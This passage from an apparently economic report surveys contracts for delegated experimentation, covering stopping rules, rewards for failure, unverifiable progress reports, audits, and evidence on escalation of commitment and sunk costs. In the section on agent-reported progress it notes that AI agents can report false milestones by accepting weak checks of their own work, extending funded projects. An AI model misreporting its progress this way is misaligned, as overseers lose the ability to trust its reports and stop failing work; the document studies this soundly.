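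| Low-ability agent's contract | Value of his work, net of effort | Rent to a high-ability agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One period | 0.0180 | 0.0360 |
| Two periods | 0.0245 | 0.0615 |

Giving low-ability agents a second period adds 0.0065 for each of them but costs the principal 0.0255 for each high-ability agent. She therefore stops low-ability agents after one period if more than about 20 percent of agents have high ability, and doesn't hire them at all if more than a third do.

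In that last case the high-ability agent earns no rent, because there is no other contract for him to take. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017) point out in *Clarifications for "Optimal Contracts for Experimentation"* that they had tacitly assumed in two of their original theorems that the principal hires both types.

A better pool of agents can therefore produce fewer successes. When 20 percent of agents have high ability, the principal allows the others two periods, and 21 percent of projects succeed. When 21 percent have high ability, she allows the others only one period, and the success rate drops to 15 percent.

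The high-ability agent still works for the efficient three periods. The principal can keep low-ability agents away from his contract by making it riskier. For example, she can pay an advance of 1.21 and charge a penalty of 2 if the agent doesn't succeed within three periods. The high-ability agent earns his 0.0615, while a low-ability agent would lose about 0.07 on average. She can't use a penalty to keep the high-ability agent away from the low-ability agent's contract, because he is less likely to incur any penalty for failure.

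Nor would she ever keep the low-ability agent working past his efficient date. That would waste effort and raise the rent as well.

The early stop also depends on doubt about whether the project is good. If everyone knew that it was, another period of the low-ability agent's work would be worth the same whether it came early or late. A late period would add little to the high-ability agent's rent, because he would probably have succeeded by then. The principal would then either let the low-ability agent work to the end or not hire him.

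The problem is harder when the more able agent should stop first, as with abilities of 0.2 and 0.5. A high-ability agent who took the other's contract might become pessimistic about the project and shirk in some periods. In one three-period example, working in the first and third periods and resting in the second is always among his best plans. Halac and colleagues find the exact contracts for this case only when nobody discounts the future, but they prove in general that the low-ability agent never works too long and that the high-ability agent works for the efficient length of time.

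### When the agent cannot pay

The principal can sell the project only to an agent who has money. Halac and colleagues also consider limited liability, under which the principal can pay the agent but can't collect anything from him. They solve the case where there is no discounting and the more able agent should work longer. Both types may now stop too early, though the less able agent still never works longer than the more able one. Neither works too long, because to make him do so the principal would have to offer a bonus of more than 1 for a success worth 1, and she could no longer recover the loss through a fee.

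In the example, limited liability shortens the project even if the principal knows that the agent has low ability. Without discounting, she must offer a bonus of 0.90 in both periods, and her expected profit is 0.18 × 0.10 = 0.018. If she allows only one period, a bonus of 0.80 is enough, and her expected profit rises to 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020. She therefore stops after one period, although the second period is worth its cost.

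The agent earns no rent from the one-period contract because his expected bonus of 0.08 equals the cost of his effort. The 2017 note corrects the original appendix on this point. The low-ability agent's rent comes from the chance to put off work and try again, so he earns it only if his contract lasts more than one period.

### When failure deserves a reward

Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Rewarding success and failure*. In their model, it can be best to pay an agent who fails and to keep him testing longer than is efficient.

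Their agent first runs tests to find out whether a product is cheap to make, and then makes it regardless of the results. He can shirk during the tests, and he knows more than the principal about how likely the low cost is. Suppose production costs either 10 or 20. An optimist thinks the low cost has a 50 percent chance, and a pessimist gives it 30 percent. When the cost is low, a test reveals this 60 percent of the time, and a test never indicates a low cost when the cost is high.

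| Failed tests | Cost the optimist expects | Cost the pessimist expects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 17.1 | 18.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 18.6 | 19.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 19.4 | 19.7 | 0.3 |

After a failure, the principal has to pay the agent at least the cost he expects. An optimist who poses as a pessimist is therefore overpaid by the difference in the last column. More tests shrink this difference, so the principal has a reason to make the pessimist test for too long.

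A pessimist may also gain from posing as an optimist. If he secretly skips three tests, he still expects a cost of 17.0, but the principal thinks an optimist has failed three times and pays him 19.4. To make honesty attractive, she can reward a declared pessimist for failing his last test. Optimists fail less often, so this reward tempts them to pose as pessimists less than a general pay rise would. She must then also raise the pessimist's rewards for success, so that he still earns more by succeeding and keeps trying.

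These results hold when tests are accurate and even the optimist starts with a fairly low belief. The pessimist tests for too long only if testing is also cheap enough. The optimist tests too little and earns nothing extra for failure. If tests are inaccurate and costly, motivating effort becomes the main problem. The principal then rewards only success, and both types stop too early, much as they do under limited liability in Halac and colleagues' model.

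The results differ mainly because Khalil and colleagues assume that production follows failure. If a failed project closes instead, the principal doesn't have to base the agent's pay on what the agent believes afterwards. The two models also differ in other ways, since the agents of Khalil and colleagues differ in optimism instead of ability and can't be fined. But Halac and colleagues find no excessive experimentation under limited liability, and they expect their method to carry over to agents who differ in optimism. The new result still requires limited liability, because without it the principal could get the efficient outcome and all the profit.

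Excessive experimentation can occur without hidden effort. *Learning from Failures* (Khalil, Lawarree and Rodivilov, 2020) had already found it in a model with hidden ability and no shirking, again with production after the tests. In that model, the less able agent gets his reward at the very end, for a failure if the testing phase is short and for a late success if it is long.

In these models, then, a research funder has no reason to pay for failure if she shuts the laboratory after a failed search, but she may have reason to if the same team will go on to build something by the older method.

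A reward for failure can also change what an agent tries. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, finds that the best pay scheme for encouraging innovation tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for long-term success. It also requires job security and prompt feedback. For managers, the scheme can combine stock options that mature late with golden parachutes, which are large payments on dismissal.

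The timing of rewards can determine whether an agent tries a new method. For example, he might choose between a known method that succeeds 60 percent of the time and a new one that has a 40 percent chance of working. If the new method works in the first year, it will work every year. If it fails, he goes back to the known method. Over two years, he can expect 1.2 successes from the known method and 1.16 from trying the new one, so if every success pays the same, he will choose the known method. Over three years, he can expect more successes from trying the new method, 1.92 compared with 1.8. If the principal pays only for a success in the second year, the agent has a 76 percent chance of being paid if he tries the new method and 60 percent if he doesn't. The threat of being fired after a failed first year would push him back toward the known method.

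### Promising to accept the first good result

Sometimes the principal is the one who wants to keep going. A client who has received an acceptable design may ask for another in the hope of something better. In *Delegating Innovation Projects with Deadline*, Rahmani and Ramachandran (2021) ask whether the client should keep the right to do this (flexible stopping) or commit to accepting and paying for the first feasible solution (committed stopping). When Xerox hired the firm Jetfax to design fax hardware, it agreed to take the first design that passed its tests. PayPal kept the right to request more designs for a new office.

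The main model has two rounds, and the client pays a fixed sum if she receives at least one feasible solution. Flexibility gives her more to choose from, but it weakens the provider's early effort, because if he does well in the first round, he may have to do a second for no extra pay.

Take the success rates and effort costs from one of the paper's illustrations. High effort costs the provider 2 and produces a feasible solution 80 percent of the time. Low effort costs 0.4 and does so 25 percent of the time. Suppose that feasible solutions are worth 12 on average, that each costs 0.5 to evaluate, and that the payment is 5.2. The client's expected profit is then:

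| Arrangement | First-round effort | Client's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Committed stopping | High | 5.9 |
| Flexible stopping | Low | 5.2 |
| Flexible stopping, if the provider worked hard anyway | High | 6.8 |

The provider works hard from the start for a payment of 4.5 under committed stopping, but would want 6.2 under flexible stopping. If the client could also choose the payment, her best choice here would be to offer only 2.9, accept a weak first round and keep stopping flexible.

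Commitment tends to do better than flexibility if the provider is capable and solutions are moderately expensive to evaluate. If evaluation is very cheap, a second look is worthwhile. If it is very expensive, the provider knows that the client will rarely ask for one. In 10,000 randomly generated cases, using the best payment for each policy, commitment did better in 18 percent (by 10 percent on average), flexibility did better in 62 percent (by 8 percent on average), and the rest were ties. Flexibility is always at least as good if there is no deadline or the provider's effort never changes.

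### Could pay make an eager agent stop?

A bonus for success gets an indifferent agent to work, but an agent who wants success more than the principal does needs different pay, because the bonus makes him harder to stop. In the running example, a success is worth 12.5 units to him and 10 to her, and he works two weeks longer than she would like. A bonus of 2.5 units for each success would raise his benefit-cost ratio from 1.5 to 2 and lengthen the overrun to 3.5 weeks.

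The principal could instead charge the agent 2.5 units for each success. Like a weekly fee, this would bring his ratio down to hers. He may find it easier to pay because he owes nothing until he succeeds. But if he values success for the fame, he may still lack the cash to pay. The charge also gives him a reason to hide his results.

Halac and colleagues note that a principal can end work on a given date by charging the agent a large sum for any later success. The more eager the agent is to succeed, the larger the charge has to be. Suppose their low-ability agent valued a success at 1.5 for its own sake. He would work for five periods without pay, and stopping him after the second would take a charge of about 0.48 on every later success. Cutting off the funds on that date would stop him however much he wanted success.

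The principal could also pay the agent to stop. Suppose both start with a belief of 0.5, and she offers him a single payment at week 12. The figures are in weeks of outside earnings.

| Agent's ratio | Smallest payment he would accept | What stopping then saves her |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

The principal loses money on both deals. She can gain only by paying the agent to give up the last part of the overrun, when extra time is worth little to him. With the mildly biased agent, an offer at week 13 would cost her about 0.10 and save her 0.24.

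A standing offer to pay him whenever he gives up would be far more expensive. To make him stop at her stopping belief, it would have to be worth 12.5 weeks of earnings, because he would lose too little by putting off a smaller sum. It would also lead people to start projects they already knew were hopeless, in order to be paid for abandoning them. All of this assumes that the agent wants money, which may not be true of an AI system.

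## When the evidence of progress comes from the agent

Under a sliding deadline, each success gives the agent more time, so he has a reason to report successes whether or not they are real. In the version of the running example where good projects succeed at a rate of 0.2 per week and bad ones at 0.05, the deadline starts at week 16 and each success adds 9.2 weeks. An agent who invents a single success extends the original term by more than half. AI agents can also produce false milestones without meaning to deceive anyone, if they accept weak checks of their own work.

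If every success is real and the agent never quits early, a bad project lasts 30 weeks on average under this rule. False milestones lengthen it:

| False milestones on a bad project | Average life of the project |
|---|---|
| None | 30 weeks |
| One every 50 weeks | 45 weeks |
| One every 25 weeks | 95 weeks |
| One every 20 weeks | 211 weeks |
| One every 17 weeks | It may never end |

If successes, real and false together, come more often than once every 9.2 weeks, the project can continue forever without reaching its deadline. Its average life stays within 10% of the proper length only if the agent invents at most one success every 190 weeks, or about one for every nine real ones.

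A principal who knows how often agents invent successes can shorten the extension she grants for each reported success. If every project, good or bad, produces one false success every 20 weeks, she should add 6.1 weeks per report instead of 9.2. Honest agents then lose a third of the extra time they have earned.

The harm from a false milestone also depends on why the agent wants to continue. Guo's agent wants real successes, so he would fake one only to keep the project going until the date he would choose to stop. The principal then loses only the value of the deadline, which is very little if he is only mildly biased. An agent who just wants the funding to last would keep inventing successes.

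An agent will admit failure only if he does at least as well by admitting it as by hiding it. Economists have worked out what this condition requires in several settings, which differ in what the agent can fake, hide or avoid finding out.

### Progress that only the agent can see

Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study a project that needs two breakthroughs. Only the agent sees the first, and he can't prove that it happened. The second completes the project and is visible to everyone. The agent can also divert the funding. Green and Taylor cite a 2006 survey in which 86 percent of software practitioners said they had come across false reporting, most often in estimates and status reports.

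Suppose each breakthrough arrives at a rate of 0.2 per week of honest work, funding costs 1 unit a week, a diverted unit is worth 1 to the agent, and the finished project is worth 50 to the principal. A single fixed deadline works badly. With a week left, an agent who has the first breakthrough has an 18 percent chance of finishing, but an agent without it has less than a 2 percent chance, so he will divert the money. The principal would like to dismiss him before that point, but if she dismissed everyone who reported no progress, he would falsely report progress.

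She could pay him to tell the truth, by offering as severance whatever he could have diverted in the remaining time. Green and Taylor find a better rule, which keeps him working. In this example it has the following steps:

- The principal guarantees funding for 9.8 weeks and asks for no reports. This date is a soft deadline.
- If the project is unfinished by then, she asks whether the agent has made the first breakthrough. If he says yes, he gets 6.6 more weeks to finish, and this deadline is hard.
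- If he says no, he goes on probation. Each week there is a 14 percent chance that she cancels the project. If he reports the breakthrough before that happens, he gets the same 6.6 weeks.

An agent with no breakthrough gains nothing by claiming one. The lie would let him divert the money for 6.6 weeks, but the average wait before cancellation on probation is also 6.6 weeks, so he could divert just as much without lying. The reward for finishing is just large enough to make honest work as attractive as diversion. An agent who has the breakthrough prefers to say so, because he has a 73 percent chance of finishing in the time allowed and doesn't want to risk cancellation.

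The project succeeds 84 percent of the time under this rule, and the principal's expected profit is 16.9. If the agent couldn't see the first breakthrough either, the principal's best expected profit would be 16.6. So even reports that she can't check raise her expected profit, provided that a "yes" triggers a short deadline.

Green and Taylor also find that the principal benefits if reporting progress takes the agent a little effort. If the effort of filing a report offsets the agent's gain from diverting a week's funds, the principal can extend the hard deadline by a week without making a lie attractive. A liar always has to file the report, while an agent who finishes before the soft deadline never does. Making the first stage moderately harder than the second also helps the principal.

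The rule requires the sponsor to cancel at random, which she may find hard to do when the time comes. In a related model with late setbacks, Feng, Westerfield and colleagues find that a sponsor who can't commit to such a lottery gives the contractor more time instead. Green and Taylor also assume the project is known to be good, so ideally nobody would cancel it. They leave open how the rule would change if a lack of progress were also evidence that the project is bad.

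### Findings that sound stronger than they are

A researcher with a real result can still exaggerate it. In *Contracting for Research*, Häfner and Taylor (2018) consider a single experiment from which the agent learns whether a project looks good or bad and how strong the evidence is. The principal sees neither and decides how much to invest based on the agent's report. Later, everyone sees whether the project succeeds.

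To stop the agent from pocketing the research budget, the principal has to reward him when the outcome bears out his report, but this reward also tempts him to exaggerate. Suppose he gets 10 units if he reports a good finding and the project then succeeds. His evidence is modest and justifies a modest investment, which gives the project a 40 percent chance of success. If he called the evidence overwhelming, she would invest more and the chance would rise to 60 percent. Exaggerating would therefore raise his expected reward from 4 units to 6.

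The principal can remove the temptation by paying a fixed 2 units for a modest report. She can also treat all very strong reports alike and cap the investment that follows them. If the capped investment gave his project only a 50 percent chance, the fixed payment could fall to 1. However, the cap makes her invest too little when the evidence really is overwhelming. Häfner and Taylor prove that some cap is always worthwhile, because the last part of a very large investment adds little, while the cap lowers the fixed payments for all weaker findings. They recommend a similar limit on strongly negative reports, which makes her invest too much when the evidence against the project is overwhelming.

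Their solution needs an outcome that eventually tests the report. A funder of basic research may never build anything that would provide one.

### Flaws that nobody looks for

An agent who can't hide bad news can still avoid finding it. *When and How to Reward Bad News* (Kuvalekar and Ravi, 2018) studies an agent who earns a wage while the project runs and divides his time between looking for proof that it works and looking for a fatal flaw. The principal sees what he finds and how he spends his time, but she can't write a contract that depends on how he spends it. She dismisses him if she becomes too pessimistic about the project.

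If the only consequence of finding a flaw is that the agent loses his job, he looks for proof of success until he is about to be dismissed. He then spends just enough time looking for flaws to keep the principal's confidence in the project steady, since failing to find a flaw is encouraging. In one of the paper's illustrations, searching for flaws works twenty times as fast as searching for success, so he then needs to spend only about 5 percent of his time on flaws to stay employed until one of the searches produces an answer.

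A small reward for bad news has no effect, because the agent starts looking for flaws in earnest only if finding one is worth as much to him as keeping his wage forever. At the running example's discount rate of 0.02, keeping the wage forever is worth 50 weeks' pay. Kuvalekar and Ravi conclude that the principal should reward bad news either as much as good news or not at all.

Paying the agent for bad news is worthwhile if flaws are quick to find and the research is expensive. If success is quick to prove, the principal should pay nothing. Between these cases, she may pay only when the project looks promising at the start, because she is then less likely to have to pay. The model ignores the possibility that the agent invents or causes flaws, which a reward of this size would encourage him to do.

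The principal can be better off not seeing how the agent spends his time, just as the investor could be better off not watching for diversion. If she can't see it, he can't reassure her with a token search for flaws. He instead looks for success until she dismisses him, which may be better for her.

### Real data, and an agent who decides when to stop

Suppose next that the agent can't alter the data but chooses when to stop collecting them. That choice alone can make a conventional statistical test unreliable. If a worthless treatment has a 5 percent chance of passing a single test, its chance of passing rises to about 19 percent when a company tests the accumulated data after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first pass.

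Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design contracts in which the agent pays a fee to enter and cannot expect to profit from a worthless project, whenever he chooses to stop. They show that the payments must follow a measure of evidence called an e-process, which is never negative and, if the project is worthless, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the agent stops. The chance that a worthless project ever reaches an evidence level of a is therefore at most 1/a, so a payment of r at that level costs the principal at most r/a on average.

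With an entry fee of 10, for example, she could promise 20 units when the evidence reaches 4 and another 40 when it reaches 8. An agent with a worthless project would get back at most 20/4 + 40/8 = 10 on average, while one with a good project and enough time would collect all 60.

The sliding deadline already uses this kind of evidence, in the form of the odds that the project is good. A bad project's odds have at most a 25 percent chance of ever reaching four times their starting value, no matter when the agent chooses to stop. But that limit assumes the data are real. If the agent invents one success every 20 weeks, the same calculation shows only that the chance is at most 86 percent. The method also relies on the fee, because if the agent risks nothing, the principal can't promise any payment that a worthless project might earn.

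In *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan 2022), the data are also public, but the agent can quit, and the principal wants to keep him from giving up too soon. The agent is a drug company that pays for a trial, and the principal is a regulator who sets the approval standard and can't pay the company. If both start with the same information, her best rule begins with a fixed standard. When the results become so poor that the company is about to quit, she lowers the standard just enough to keep the trial going. She lowers the standard further only if the results reach a new low, and she never raises it. At some point she gives up and rejects the drug.

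Long trials therefore lead to more wrong approvals. If she approves a drug when the chance that it works reaches 95 percent, one in 20 approved drugs does not work. If she has had to lower the standard to 90 percent, one in ten does not work.

A company may also know more about its drug than the regulator does before the trial starts. She can then offer a fast track with a low standard, but if the results fall to a set level, the company has to leave it and meet a higher standard. Suppose the fast track requires results that are eight times as likely from a good drug as from a bad one, and the company has to leave if they become four times as likely from a bad drug. The table compares two companies that enter it:

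| Company's own estimate that its drug works | Chance of being thrown out | Chance that the drug works if approved on the fast track |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 92% |
| 30% | 70% | 77% |

The weaker company has more to fear from the higher standard, so it has less reason to exaggerate. McClellan compares this with the US Food and Drug Administration's programs for faster approval, which also allow a drug to be removed after poor trial results. The regulator can keep to the falling standard without committing to it in advance, but the fast track requires commitment. The regulator may even gain if trials become more expensive for companies, because the expense deters those that privately expect to fail.

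### What honesty costs

Audits are the most direct remedy for false milestones, but they work poorly on an agent who is about to be stopped anyway. Suppose he cares only about funded weeks, has reached the deadline and can invent a success worth 9.2 more weeks. A check always exposes the lie and ends the project. If honest failure also ends it, he has nothing to lose by lying, so the principal has to check every reported success. She can check fewer if she gives him something for stopping honestly:

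| What an honest stop is worth to him | Share of reported successes she must check |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| 3 weeks of funding | 68% |
| 6 weeks of funding | 35% |
| 9.2 weeks of funding | None |

The person delegating the project pays for a check when the agent reports success, and pays the agent for stopping honestly when the project fails. If most projects fail and checks are cheap, she should rely mainly on checks. If failures are rare or checks are expensive, rewarding the agent for stopping makes more sense.

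Stricter standards can be set without audits or rewards, but they cause some good projects to be rejected. In *Delegating Experiments*, Wittbrodt and Yoder (2025) study a regulator who can't pay the agent, a drug company, or promise it approval. She can only decide which tests to accept. Her best option is to offer a menu of tests, because the company's choice reveals what it privately believes about its drug. To keep that choice honest, however, she has to accept tests that reject too many good drugs.

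A more basic objection is that checking research may cost as much as doing it. Green and Taylor give this as one reason sponsors rely on reports they can't verify. The objection is weaker for reported successes than for reported failures. A funder could check a claim of excess heat in one of Google's 420 nickel samples by having someone else retest that sample, but she would have to repeat the whole search to confirm that none of the 420 produced excess heat.

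She can still check with little effort whether the agent did the work. If an agent had invented a tenth of the records in a search of that size, an inspector who examined the raw instrument data for 20 random samples would have an 88 percent chance of picking at least one invented record. However, the inspector might not recognize it, especially if the agent is the only expert.

The principal can also choose a project that is easier to check. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* points out that a prototype can reveal a project's quality for much less than the full cost. But an extra stage may slow the work. *Split project* gives the example of a biotech firm that could seek a complete treatment in one step, or first identify a key compound and then improve the formula. The two-step route lets the firm assess progress halfway, but it needs two breakthroughs instead of one.

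## Failing projects continued by people and firms

A cutoff rule is worth having only if agents want to continue longer than the people who pay them. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied a related tendency called escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because of their earlier part in it. Economists have looked for it in the records of sports teams, investors and drug companies. Much of the evidence suggests that people continue failing projects too long, but later, better-controlled studies often find a weaker effect than the famous studies did, or no effect. Some decision-makers also continue because it serves their own interests, not because they have made a mistake.

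### Staw's two investments

Barry Staw ran the classic experiment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research and development. The other half read that somebody else had already chosen. All of them then saw results for the next five years, in which either only the chosen division or only the other one had recovered. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows the average amount they gave to the division chosen first.

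| | It had done badly | It had done well |
|---|---|---|
| The student had chosen it | $13.07 million | $9.18 million |
| Someone else had chosen it | $9.43 million | $8.35 million |

Students gave a division much more than half of the money only if they had chosen it themselves and it had failed. Staw concluded that they were trying to justify their first decision. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), who later gave a version of the task to a language model, report in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* that Staw's students wrote their names on each page of the case materials, which reinforced their responsibility for the decision.

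The task differs from the stopping problem because nobody could stop. The students had to spend the whole $20 million on the two divisions. They may also have thought that a struggling division needed research more than a healthy one. Even students with no part in the first decision gave slightly more to the division chosen earlier when it had done badly.

A further problem is that the students who made the first choice picked the division they believed in, while many of the others inherited a choice they would not have made. The first group may therefore have reinvested because they were more optimistic about the division, rather than to justify their earlier choice. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) tested this in *Preference-Based Escalation* and found that people who merely agreed with the first decision reinvested about as much as people who had made it.

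An agent's beliefs can also diverge from the principal's after the first decision. Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that people responsible for the first investment judged new evidence as more favorable to reinvesting than others did, although they did not search for evidence more selectively. This judgment partly explained why they reinvested more. A principal with such an agent would do well to have someone else interpret the results.

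Attempts to repeat Staw's finding have had mixed success. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, used only the condition in which people had chosen a failing division, and saw no escalation. Some participants cut its funds and the rest split the money about equally. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran all four conditions with 365 Polish speakers, about 50 percent more people than Staw had. Their participants gave more to whichever division had done well, regardless of who had made the first choice. Only 40 split the money equally, so most had apparently thought about the task.

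Staw's students briefly justified their first choice in writing, which may have made them feel more responsible. Białek and colleagues left out this step. FORRT's database of replications lists their failed replication and one mixed result for *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. If personal responsibility matters, its effect is probably smaller or less dependable than the $13 million figure suggests.

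### Money that is already gone

Past spending might lead people to continue a project even if they don't feel responsible for it. Economists call unrecoverable spending a sunk cost. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students whether an airline company should pay for a plane that radar can't detect, after a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Versions of the question differed in how much the company had already spent and in whether the student answered as its president or as an observer.

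| Student's role | Already spent | Still to spend | Would go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | About $9 million | $1 million | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| President | Nothing | $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| President | Nothing | $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Observer | About $9 million | $1 million | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Observer | Nothing | $1 million | 2 of 37 (5%) |

The difference is very large, and most of it remains when the student is only an observer. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of past spending, because the rows also differ in what the remaining money buys. In the first row, $1 million buys the last tenth of a $10 million plane. In the second, it buys a whole $1 million plane, and in the third, $10 million buys a whole $10 million plane. If a finished $10 million plane could still earn $2 million, it would be worth spending the last $1 million to finish it, but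 not $10 million to build it from the start. In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, Conlon and Garland (1993) varied past spending separately from how close the project was to completion. Closeness to completion had a strong effect on willingness to continue, and past spending had none.

Past spending may also make people more optimistic about a project. In another version of the plane question, students put the chance of financial success at 41 percent on average when the money had already been spent and 34 percent when it had not. If past spending raised the agent's estimate of the odds in the running example by the same proportion, he would continue for another week and a half. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or people adopted it to defend a decision they had already made.

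Their best-known question looks like weaker evidence in light of their later ones. Students imagined that they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another on the same weekend, and expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. Another group imagined winning a trip for free, and 44 of 86 chose the $100 one although they had spent nothing. The price may simply have made that trip seem better. In a later run of the original question with 181 students, only 34 percent chose the $100 trip. Students who had just covered sunk costs in an economics course answered much like the others.

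Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment in which they randomly charged people buying season tickets at a university theater either the normal price of $15 or a price discounted by $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, and the discount groups used 3.3. The groups did not differ significantly in the second half. The sample had only 54 people, and price had no significant effect over the season as a whole.

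Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, distinguish progress decisions, such as putting more money into a project, from utilization decisions, such as going to a play you have paid for. They analyzed 98 effect sizes, keeping the two kinds separate, and found clear evidence that sunk costs affect decisions, though how much depends on the kind of decision. The effect fades with time in utilization decisions, and older adults are less prone to it than younger ones. Familiarity with economic decision-making did not reliably reduce it.

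Roth and colleagues also describe studies that found no sunk-cost effect. In a computer game by Friedman and colleagues, players paid for voyages to islands where they dug for treasure, and the cost of the voyage did not affect how long they kept digging. In Zambia, Ashraf and colleagues sold a water purifier to households at different prices, and those who had paid more did not use it more. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical stories and the opposite effect in actual behavior. Effort already spent may matter even less than money. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) report that a series of direct replications failed to confirm an earlier finding that people stick with a choice because they have put mental work into it.

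The largest review of the causes is *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), in which Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues examined more than 160 studies. They grouped the causes into features of the project, the psychology of the decision-maker, social pressures and the structure of the organization. They found strong support for money and time already spent as a cause. Many of the studies are questionnaires like the one about the plane, so the review can show that the pattern is common but not that it is always an error.

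### Why a failed project proves little

Field studies involve real stakes, but hindsight can distort their findings. In the running example, a principal who follows her own ideal rule spends 12 weeks on every bad project, so someone who looked only at those projects would see only waste. Barkett and colleagues list case studies that earlier researchers have used to illustrate escalation, including the Sydney Opera House, which few people now wish had not been built.

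Researchers also have to separate bias from good private information. To do so, they need something that changes past spending or who decides, without changing the project's prospects. If they can't find that, they can compare how continued projects turn out under decision-makers with different private interests.

Professional basketball seems to offer a good test, because teams draft new players in a fixed order and the players' later performance is public. Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, followed 241 players from the first two rounds of the 1980 to 1986 drafts. Teams gave more playing time to players they had drafted earlier, even after the analysis allowed for scoring, other measures of performance, injuries and position. For each place later in the draft, a player played up to 23 fewer minutes in his second season, so a player drafted ten places later would have played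 almost three minutes less per game. First-round players also stayed in the league about three years longer than second-round players.

A coach who keeps playing an early pick may know something that the statistics miss, such as how much the player is likely to improve. Camerer and Weber (1999) tested this and other rational explanations in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, and found that the effect of draft order became weaker but did not disappear. In *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2015) compared players chosen just before and just after two cutoffs, the end of the lottery (the picks at the very top of the draft) and the end of the first round. Players on either side of a cutoff should be about equally talented, but teams treat them as different grades of investment. Those chosen just before a cutoff got no extra playing time,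 so a good part of the original result probably reflected talent.

Marius Guenzel's *In Too Deep* (2025) uses a cleaner source of variation, from company takeovers in which the buyer promises a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rises between signing and completion, the buyer pays more, for reasons unrelated to how well it chose. Guenzel found that firms that had paid more because of such market rises were less likely to sell the acquired business later. Moving from the lower quarter to the upper quarter of these accidental costs reduced the rate of sale by 8 to 9 percent. So if 100 of every 1,000 such businesses would otherwise have been sold, about 91 or 92 would be.

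The effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had made the purchase was still in office. A rising market could also explain the effect by making the acquired business more valuable, but that value should not depend on whether the same chief executive is in office. The comparison is close to one between two projects with equal prospects and different past costs, and it suggests a real sunk-cost error of modest size.

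In *Heads or Tails* (2021), Steven Levitt used a coin toss to study people who could not decide whether to make a major change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship. He reports that people assigned to make the change by the toss were more likely to do so, and were happier six months later, than people assigned to stay put. People on the fence should have done about equally well either way if they had been weighing the options correctly, so they seem to have been waiting too long to change. The participants were volunteers who rated their own happiness, so the result may not carry over to a company's decision about a research project.

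### Investors and drug companies

Venture capitalists release money in rounds, partly so that they can drop companies that disappoint. In *Throwing Good Money after Bad?* (2007), Isin Guler combined interviews with records of American venture investments and found that investors became less likely to end an investment the more rounds they had taken part in. Expected returns fell over the same rounds, which suggests that investors weren't continuing simply because the weak companies had already dropped out. Guler traces the pattern partly to relations with co-investors and to politics inside the investment firms, where a partner who votes to stop funding a colleague's company may later need that colleague's vote.

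Tian and Wang (2014) took a more favorable view of similar behavior in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*. They measured an investor's tolerance by how long it had kept funding companies that eventually failed. Companies with more tolerant investors were more innovative after they went public, especially in fields where failure was common. The sample contains only companies that went public, so it shows the benefit of patience but not the money lost on companies that never got that far. Still, an investor with a long record of funding failures may be making a mistake or following a policy that pays for itself through a few large successes.

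Guedj and Scharfstein's *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004) compared small drug companies that had never brought a drug to market with large, established ones. The data covered 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. The small companies were more likely to move a drug from the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, to the second, which looks for signs that the drug works. But their second-phase results were much less promising, and fewer of their drugs reached the third phase or won approval.

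Small companies advanced more drugs than large ones and got worse results, which suggests that they stopped at a lower belief in a drug's success. If they had merely had weaker drugs and stopped at the same belief as large companies, they would have advanced fewer drugs. If they had advanced more because they privately knew their drugs were good, their later results should have been at least as strong as those of large companies.

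The difference is better explained by the managers' jobs than by past spending, since large companies had also paid for the first phase. The managers of a small company often had only one viable drug, so abandoning it could end the company and their jobs, while a large company could move its managers to another drug. The pattern was stronger among small companies with plenty of cash, which could afford to continue but could have returned the money to shareholders instead. These managers seem to have had a private interest in continuing, which teaching them about sunk costs would not remove. The earlier test for an agent who mainly wants his post to last was to offer him another post, which large companies in effect do routinely.

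Joshua Krieger (2021) found in *Trials and Terminations* that drug companies became more than twice as likely to end a project after a competitor's drug failed, if that drug was for the same disease and used the same technology. A biased agent in Guo's model would do the same, whereas one who wanted only to keep his funding would ignore the news if he could.

### What makes people stop sooner

Changing the decision-maker is the remedy with the most evidence. Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions*, found that companies were more likely to sell unprofitable acquisitions around the time they changed chief executive. This was true even when the previous chief executive had retired, which makes it less likely that the bad acquisition had caused the departure. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Barsade and Koput followed 132 California banks for nine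 years and found that turnover among senior managers predicted larger write-offs of bad loans.

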